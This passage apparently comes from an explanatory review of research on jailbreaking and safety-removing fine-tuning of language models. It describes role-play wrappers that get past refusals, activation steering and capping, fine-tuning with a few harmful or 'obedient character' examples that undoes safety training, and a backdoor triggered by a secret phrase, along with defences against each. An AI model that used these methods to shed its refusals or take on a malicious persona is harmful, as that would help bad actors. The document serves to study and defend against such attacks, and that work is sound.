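A harder problem is that some of the loss between the two places comes from how these models are designed. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so closing instructions can change the activations that come after the request but not those at the request itself. The high score at the request is therefore partly automatic, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim to have shown that information failed to pass from one place to the other.

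For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts included a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts left it out. The fall in refusals and the change in scores may therefore partly reflect the missing instruction rather than the role-play. Gemma's chat format doesn't accept standing instructions, so its prompts had none in either condition. It still showed the same pattern, with a score of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, compared with 0.26 at the start of the answer when refusals held. The missing instruction can't explain Gemma's results, but it could still have affected the other models.

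### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the standing instructions the same and tested every combination of the wrapper's three parts. The persona describes the model's identity and assignment, the scenario frames the request, and the closing instructions set the task, the rules and the answer format. The table averages results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both collections and all four wrappers. The remaining answers neither refused nor gave harmful help.

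| Parts included | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Separately, the wrapper's three parts raise the rate of harmful help by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points. If those effects simply added up, the model would give harmful help about 35% of the time under the full wrapper, less than half the measured rate.

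The persona alone did very little, whereas a villain persona alone sharply raised Qwen3-32B's rate in tests by Qin and colleagues. The choice of character probably explains much of the difference, because the wrappers cast the model as an analyst, an officer or a security tester, none of whom has an obvious reason to help a criminal.

A language model judged the answers and marked about 16% of its judgements as uncertain. Across all four models, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful help by 12.4 points. That effect could disappear or reverse if every uncertain judgement were wrong in the same direction. The scenario and the closing instructions had larger effects, each measured with the other present, and in that case these would shrink but stay positive.

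### Restoring refusal

Scores like these show only a correlation, so Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations. They added the missing part of the contrast at the marker tokens before the answer and left the prompt unchanged:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha (r - \delta)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With the best settings, Llama refused every request that it had previously complied with under a wrapper. The edit worked less consistently on other models. It restored 71% of Qwen2.5's AdvBench refusals under the academic wrapper. For Qwen3 on AdvBench, the best setting restored almost every refusal under the security exercise and almost none under the military briefing. Removing the plain contrast from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

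These are the best results from many layers and strengths, and the researchers measured them on the same requests they had used to compute the edit. They also applied this repair only to harmful requests, so the results don't show how many harmless requests the edited models would have refused.

In a stricter test, the researchers built the edit from one set of requests and evaluated it on another. They kept the scenario in the prompt and moved the activations at the start of the answer towards their average for harmful prompts without the scenario. They then applied the same edit to the harmless counterparts. The table gives the changes in percentage points for prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona.

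| Model | Harmful help | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The models whose harmful help fell the most after this edit also refused the largest share of harmless requests. Gemma went from refusing about 1% of harmless requests to refusing 89%. The edit is therefore evidence that activations at the start of the answer control refusal, but using it as a defence would make Gemma nearly useless.

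A narrower edit had a smaller side effect. Attention heads move information between tokens. In one layer of Llama, the researchers replaced the output of three heads with their output on the same request without its scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing the output of randomly chosen heads from the same layer did not reproduce the effect. The method needs a run of each request without its scenario, which a developer would not normally have, and 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the analysis.

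Low refusal of harmless requests is also limited evidence here that the model answered them usefully, because the wrapper had spoiled Llama's answers to the harmless counterparts before any edit. The judge rated 14.3% of them useful and 57.4% incoherent, repetitive or off-topic, and it classed 31.4% as harmful help. The researchers had not independently checked the counterparts and later found two faulty ones. They could not tell whether the harmful labels reflected real drift or mistakes by the judge.

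Chowdhury and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the security exercise raised the rate of harmful help from 2.5% to 34.2%, a much smaller rise than in the small models. The score again fell sharply between the request and the start of the answer. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering barely reduced harmful help, which it still gave on 91.1% of the wrapped AdvBench requests. All the tests were in English on open models, and the three heads are known to matter only in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

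### The Assistant Axis

The drift account comes from work on how models represent characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Different characters might answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed the answers that were not in character.

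The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan were at one end, and an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were close to the consultant's end.

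Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's default state and the average role:

$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant along this axis made the model more likely to identify as the character it was playing. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it. After a push, it said it was born in São Paulo.

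The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to act as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which they prompted to finish sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models wrote more completions in the voice of therapists and consultants and fewer in the voice of speakers with a religious purpose. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which later training selects from characters that the model learned in pretraining.

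### Which conversations drift

The researchers had other language models play users to see where ordinary conversations fall on the axis, running 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges on each of four themes. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but moved well away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three language models played the user.

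Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant. Messages that pressed it to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice moved it away. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the one before. The position depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the word "drift" is misleading if it suggests a slow slide with some momentum.

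Models farther from the Assistant also tended to give more harmful answers. The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The correlation between the model's position after the first turn and its rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the rate also depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

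### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question, using the prompts that Shah and colleagues generated in 2023. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the Assistant lowered the rate, but constant steering also changes answers that need no correction.

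Their alternative, activation capping, acts only when the model has moved too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, an activation at position 7 stays where it is, and one at position 3 moves up by 2. The researchers set $\tau$ at about the position of an average Assistant answer and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

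Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had succeeded at least 65% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter still worked with it. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on jailbreaks of this kind, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds.

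A capped model can still play a character. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The uncapped model supplied unethical information, while the capped model stayed in character but suggested legal alternatives or declined. Ordinary requests for practical explanations also partly undid the jailbreak. After several of them, the uncapped Qwen returned to the Assistant's normal range and refused half the time when asked how to obtain a fake passport.

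The three models are not frontier models, and none ran with reasoning on. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

### Persona vectors

The method behind the axis extends earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions for single traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts from a plain description of a trait and collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The vector is the difference between the two averages, as with the refusal direction. Adding a multiple of the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also track how far a model's activations lie along the vector without changing them.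 Chen and colleagues used this measurement to detect personality changes caused by fine-tuning.

A persona vector can separate an angel role from a demon role, which the Assistant Axis cannot. But some traits are harder to bring out than others. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering towards "self-interested", which conflicts with safety training, had little effect even at high strength.

*VSPO* (2026) cites evidence that results depend heavily on how researchers build a steering vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they apply it, and that one vector may change several traits at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit using 53 such vectors, cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. Successful steering with one vector therefore doesn't show that the model uses that direction. The same caution applies to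 the Assistant Axis and to the edits that restored refusal.

### Comparing the two accounts

The two studies looked for different things, and the harm-signal study can miss drift away from the Assistant because it subtracts harmless prompts from harmful prompts in the same wrapper. If the wrapper moves both kinds of prompt equally far from the Assistant, the movement cancels out. It also cancels out of the repair vector $r - \delta$, so the repair restored refusals without directly reversing any shift that the harmful and harmless prompts shared. This favours the harm-signal account for these wrappers, although the repair could still have moved the model along the Assistant axis if the repair vector partly points in that direction.

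The choice of characters also suggests that drift away from the Assistant persona does not fully explain why these wrappers work. Two of the four cast the model as an analyst, and Lu and colleagues found that "analyst" was among the roles closest to the Assistant in both Gemma and Qwen. A model playing an analyst may have hardly left the Assistant persona, yet the academic wrapper got past nearly all refusals. Even the historical wrapper, the least effective of the four, got past at least about 70% of refusals in every model. Drift better explains the effects of villain roles and of long, emotional conversations in which nobody was trying to jailbreak the model.

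Restoring the contrast produced refusals, while steering towards the Assistant mostly led models to engage with the question but give a harmless answer. This could mean that the two interventions act on separate processes, or that one affects a decision that the other does not.

The accounts may also describe two steps of one process. If refusing is a habit of the Assistant persona, a model that has left the persona could recognize harm without refusing. The missing standing instruction fits this reading, since removing a line that tells the model to be a helpful assistant might itself weaken the persona. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found overlapping internal signs of character in jailbroken models and in models that had become malicious through fine-tuning. But they had first trained their models to have a bad character, so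 the result may not apply to ordinary chat models.

An experiment that could separate the accounts would use one model and the same matched requests throughout. It would vary the character, for example an analyst or a villain, independently of the scenario and closing instructions, and keep the standing instructions fixed. For every prompt, the researchers would record both the harm contrast and the position on the Assistant Axis at the start of the answer. They would then repair the contrast after removing any part of the repair that lies along the axis:

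$$(r - \delta) - \langle r - \delta, v \rangle \, v$$

They would also cap the axis without touching the contrast, and apply both edits to the harmless requests. Each account predicts a different result:

| Test | Harm-signal account | Drift account |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in a full wrapper | Contrast weak, position near the Assistant | Position far from the Assistant |
| Repair with the axis part removed | Refusals return | Few refusals return |
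| Cap on the axis | Little change in harmful answers | Harmful answers fall |

If the cap reduced harmful answers and also strengthened the contrast, drift away from the Assistant would probably be a cause of the weak contrast. The researchers could then apply the cap again while holding the contrast at its weakened level. If harmful answers still fell, drift would also contribute to them in some way other than by weakening the contrast.

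## How a little further fine-tuning restores harmful answers

Further training changes a model's parameters, so its effect lasts, whereas steering and capping affect the model only while someone is editing its activations. In late 2023, four research groups showed that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning could make safety-trained chat models answer most of the requests they had refused.

### The experiments of 2023

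Outsiders could retrain two of the best-known chat models of the time because Meta had recently released the parameters of Llama 2 and OpenAI had begun to sell fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then gave it 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only answers with a 5, the most harmful score, counted as harmful. Ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ten examples raised the share of harmful answers to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%, where it stayed with a hundred.

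In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 examples each, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions before the fine-tuning and between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The training was in English, but the larger of the two Llama 2 models also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

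Size offered no protection. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single processor. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters $W$ alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$, so training them takes little compute. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained model refused five. Lermen and colleagues did not publish their training data or exact method.

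In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) worked with OpenAI to try the same thing on GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. A weaker model with its safeguards removed wrote the 340 training answers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 answered four of 59 test requests, mostly borderline ones such as a request for an article promoting gambling. Afterward, it answered 56.

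| Study | Model | Training examples | Reported cost | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 | not given | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 100 | one processor-hour | 0% | 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | not published | under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |
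| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The last two columns measure different things in different rows. Lermen and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, a much looser test than the top score that Qi and colleagues required. The cost for GPT-4 is partly a guess because OpenAI had not yet set a public price for fine-tuning it. Most of that estimate is pay for people to write the harmful requests.

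### Losing safety without harmful data

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples that contained nothing harmful. Some taught the model that it had a new identity, whose main trait was obedience, and others showed it carrying out harmless tasks in that character's voice. After this training, when instructed to play the character, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave top-scoring harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests and Llama 2 to as many as 72.1%. The same role-play jailbreak had produced none from either model before the training. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the examples.

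Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, as a business might before launching a product. This weakened the models' safeguards even though the training had no hostile purpose.

| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
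| LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened safeguards against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than against other harmful requests, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers may have given these subjects less safety training, or that pretraining may have covered them unevenly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

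A simple remedy is to add refusals to the training data. Mixing 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. Safe examples helped less with the Alpaca data, where the rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%. The model never became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

### Why so few examples are enough

If the model already knows how to answer, the examples only have to change whether it does. A small calculation shows why this is easy to teach. The next-token loss for an example answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into a part for the first $k$ tokens and a part for the rest:

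$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(y_{\le k} \mid x) - \log p(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

Suppose a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.02, but predicts the later tokens of a harmful answer with an average probability of 0.6, much as its base model would. Training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The opening gets a push of 0.98 and a typical later token gets a push of 0.4. The later tokens also differ from one example to the next, so their pushes partly cancel, while every example pushes the opening in the same direction. After a few examples, the main change is that the model has learned to start answering.

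The numbers are invented, but the amount of data in the real experiments supports the idea. Zhan and colleagues used 340 examples, totaling 87,743 tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining text was about 67 million times as long. A training set that small could not teach a model about malware, fraud and weapons from scratch.

Some of the results are hard to explain unless the models already had the harmful knowledge. Yang and colleagues tested their models on questions from three categories, including hate speech and malware, that they had left out of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on data that also left out copyright, Lermen and colleagues' model refused almost no requests about it. The obedient-character examples contained no harmful information, so whatever the models said about crimes afterwards came from earlier training or was made up. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 went beyond the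 knowledge of the model that wrote its training examples. After a few preliminary turns of conversation, it gave detailed answers about modifying a weapon, a task at which open models had done badly.

These results show that fine-tuning made the models more willing to answer, and that the change spread well beyond the examples. They are weaker evidence that the answers were correct. The two people who rated Llama's answers for Yang and colleagues gave 76% of them the highest rating for harm, but did not rate their accuracy. None of the four studies used the same examples to fine-tune a comparison model that had never learned the dangerous subjects. Later researchers built such models by filtering the pretraining data.

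Other evidence fits the explanation without proving it. Shallow safety alignment would make refusals easy to undo, and so would a thin wrapper like the one Jain and colleagues found. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the process inside Llama 3.1 8B as it trained on ten harmful examples. They used several basic refusal directions $B$ and measured how strongly each harmful request activated them:

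$$\lVert B^\top h \rVert$$

where $h$ is the activation. This quantity fell steadily, and the directions themselves shifted away from where they had been in the original model. The attack success rate rose at the same time. Asif and Amiri conclude that the model was losing a specific structure, and that general forgetting is not an adequate explanation. However, quantities that change together during training may share a cause, so the curves do not show that the shift produced the harmful answers.

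In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that a very small change to a model's parameters can restore harmful answers. They trained a model on harmful examples while forcing its parameters to stay close to the original ones. The share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while the distance from the original parameters barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task normally moved the parameters more than twice as far. When the team restricted training to a tiny, randomly chosen set of possible changes, harmful answers still came back in every trial. A great many small changes seem to restore compliance, which makes it difficult to block them all.

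### Newer models, and training for role-play

Models released since 2023 lose their refusals in the same way. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer open-weight models on 100 harmful examples, on school mathematics problems, or on database code. The table gives the attack success rate before training and after the longest run.

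| Model | Before | Harmful examples | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 100% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 100% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 100% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

The type of harmless data mattered. Code did more damage than mathematics in every model, and the damage increased with longer training.

Commercial services are harder to study because the provider can inspect the uploaded data and reject it. OpenAI began to filter some harmful examples after Zhan and colleagues reported their result, but their training set still got through. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, reported that they could still use the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to train the companies' models to comply with requests for serious criminal help. Their method trains a model to respond to a jailbreak prompt, so it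 combines fine-tuning with jailbreaking, much as the obedient-character examples did.

Companies that make companion apps and games fine-tune models for role-play, which is risky even if every training example is harmless. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, and it fell further for more villainous characters. One model adopted the playful manner of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, while justifying harmful help.

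This resembles the effect of villain prompts, but here the character is part of the model's parameters, so it remains when the prompt is gone. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep the character and restore the refusals. Their method, SaRFT, scores every training example twice, using the original model and two prompted versions of it. One version has the character's profile in its instructions, and the other also has instructions to be unsafe. Each score measures how much likelier the example's answer becomes when those instructions are added:

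$$S_{\text{character}} = \log P_{\text{character}} - \log P_{\text{original}}, \qquad S_{\text{unsafe}} = \log P_{\text{unsafe}} - \log P_{\text{original}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability that one version of the model gives to the answer. If the second score is higher, the example resembles unsafe behaviour more than it resembles the character. On those examples, training penalises the model for departing from its original answers. The table gives average refusal rates over ten characters, for plain harmful requests and for requests inside five kinds of jailbreak.

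| Model | Plain: original | Plain: ordinary role-play training | Plain: SaRFT | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: ordinary role-play training | Jailbreaks: SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 78.8% | 46.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 45.6% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 30.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

SaRFT recovered much of the lost safety, and the models trained with it played their characters about as well as models given ordinary training. Role-play training made Llama much easier to jailbreak, but not the other two models, which were already easy to jailbreak. The experiment used ordinary role-play data, so it doesn't test what happens when a customer mixes deliberately harmful examples into a character's dialogue.

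### Training methods that preserve refusals

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers can change the training procedure. Several earlier defences keep the parameters or activations close to those of the original model, or mix refusals into the customer's data. Lu and colleagues compared some of them on Llama 3.1 8B, using training sets in which one example in ten was harmful. The table shows averages over four tasks. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model classed as harmful, and the task score combines accuracy and win rates on the customer's intended task.

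| Training method | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Safety Anchor | 5.7 | 78.2 |

DeepAlign aims to make safety training reach past the first few tokens of an answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had tested it on purely harmful data and found a similar limit. DeepAlign held the attack success rate to between 5% and 11% after a short fine-tuning run, but the rate reached 25% to 30% after the longest. Lisa and the other defences they tested ended up worse. A short test can therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

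Lu and colleagues' own method applies its constraint at the end of the network, to the activation from which the model chooses its next token. Before fine-tuning begins, the provider records this activation for a few harmful requests. Training then adds a penalty for moving away from it:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

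where $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the recorded requests, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change internally as long as it arrives at the same place when it is about to answer a harmful request. Lu and colleagues report that even one recorded request kept the harmful score below 10.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues remove the harmful part of each update. They found that the gradients which preserve safety lie in a small number of directions, and that one safe example is enough to estimate the main one. Updates for an ordinary task often push against it. In the simplest case, with a single safety direction $s$ of length 1 and a task gradient $g$, the corrected gradient is

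$$g' = g - \langle g, s \rangle s \quad \text{if } \langle g, s \rangle < 0$$

and $g$ is left alone otherwise. They report that this restored nearly all of the original safety and kept the gains on the customer's task.

In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) vary the strength of the constraint from one batch of training examples to the next. A classifier estimates the risk $s_t$ of each batch, and the loss is

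$$L_t = (1 - \beta_t)\, L_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\, s_t$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. A risky batch therefore holds the model close to its original behaviour, and a safe batch lets it learn. The classifier can read the risk from the model's activations before any answer begins, which agrees with the earlier findings that models keep an internal signal of harm. After training on 300 harmful examples, the attack success rate was about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning and between 1.7% and 9.1% with the adaptive method, across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A simpler method with a fixed constraint had already reduced it to between 4.3% and 14.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B the two were almost equal, at 3.7% and 4.3%, so for that model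 the constraint mattered much more than adapting it.

A provider can also remove the dangerous examples. *GradShield*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), estimates how far each training example would push the model towards compliance. It compares the update from that example with the gradient of a simple safety score, the model's preference for beginning its answer to a harmful request with "I" rather than "Sure". It then drops the examples with the highest estimates. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this kept the attack success rate below 6%.

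GradShield's weakness is that it filters the training data only if a safety test fails. The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the data, then runs the test. Hu and colleagues assume that this test is reliable. They exclude attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher, and backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. Qi and colleagues had already built a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Their model gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of the same requests with it. A model like that would probably pass the safety test, so the provider would not filter the data.

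All these methods defend against a customer who can only upload data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the training and can leave out the penalty, the corrected gradient or the filter. Researchers study separately, under the name tamper resistance, whether a developer can build resistance into the model itself.

### Measuring safety and ability together

Fine-tuning can make a model's text less coherent, and a judge may mistake incoherent text for unsafe answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks. After each pass through the data, they measured the models' task accuracy, their coherence, and their safety on 1,840 harmful requests.

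Training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions caused the most trouble. Some models picked up the format and replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Llama Guard's training data probably contained no such answers.

The result for coherent models also depended on the judge. Llama Guard estimates whether an answer is harmful, while another classifier in the study classifies whether it complies with the request. The two gave different results for how fine-tuning on the Alpaca data affected safety. An answer that explains the risks of a dangerous act without giving instructions may comply and still be harmless.

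Vishnubhotla and colleagues found less lasting damage to safety than the earlier studies did. Safety generally got worse early in training and then improved. By the end, when the models were best at their tasks, both 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as they had at the start. Only the smallest model, with one billion parameters, became more harmful on average.

This appears to contradict Zhang, Ma and colleagues, whose rates kept rising, even though both teams trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of mathematics problems. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained for longer, and they used different harmful requests and a different classifier to judge the answers. At the training length where the other study stopped, their rate for Llama on mathematics was 7.6%, up from 1.5%. That increase is real but fairly small, and a change of judge could hide it. The findings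 on harmless data therefore depend on how a study is run, unlike those on harmful data, where success rates near 100% have appeared with many models and several judges.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings that work best on the intended task, as a real customer would, and measuring safety with those settings. A defence that prevents harmful answers by stopping the model from learning would then count as a failure.

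### How good the recovered answers are

The 2023 studies checked that fine-tuned models had kept their general ability. After retraining, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 63% on a broad knowledge test, up from 62%, and GPT-4 scored 81.3%, down from 82.0%. The training therefore did not damage the models overall, but the scores don't measure the accuracy of answers to harmful requests, because the test included no questions that the original model would refuse.

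Researchers can't easily check instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless subjects with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and marked the results. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{jailbroken}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}$$

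The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak. If a model gets 80% of questions right before it is trained to refuse them, and 40% of its jailbroken answers are right, the tax is 50%. Eight jailbreaks tested on five sets of questions consistently reduced accuracy, by as much as 92%. An attack can therefore get past every refusal and still produce mostly wrong answers.

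The jailbreak tax varies, however. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 expert jailbreaks and reached the conclusion in its title. Harmful fine-tuning may also reduce accuracy less than a prompt that makes the model work in a strange format, since a fine-tuned model can answer a plain question. The unchanged test scores fit this, but a direct comparison would need the kind of questions that Nikolić and colleagues used.

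*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The team acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, rewarding it for success on relevant tasks. This kind of training can add skills, whereas fine-tuning on a hundred example answers mostly changes a model's willingness to answer. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields, and at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but they apply only to one model and the attacks that one team tried, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

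Written tests also don't measure whether a person can carry out the instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled a procedure for working with viruses. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

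Those percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit to beginners, but a model that nearly doubled their success rate could have gone undetected. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

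Developers describe their strongest 2026 models differently. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for computer security, the first of its models to reach that level, and restricted access to the full capability.

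These statements and the trial's results can both be right. An expert who asks a model about one difficult step needs different help from a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory, and an attack on a computer system involves no laboratory work. The developers' judgements rest largely on their own tests, which outsiders can only partly check. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much a 2026 model without its refusals would help a beginner.

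## How narrow fine-tuning can bring out a malicious character

Harmful fine-tuning usually makes a model answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on one narrow kind of bad example can also make a model malicious when nobody asks for anything harmful. They called this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training brings out a villainous character the model learned in pretraining.

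### Insecure code and the security course

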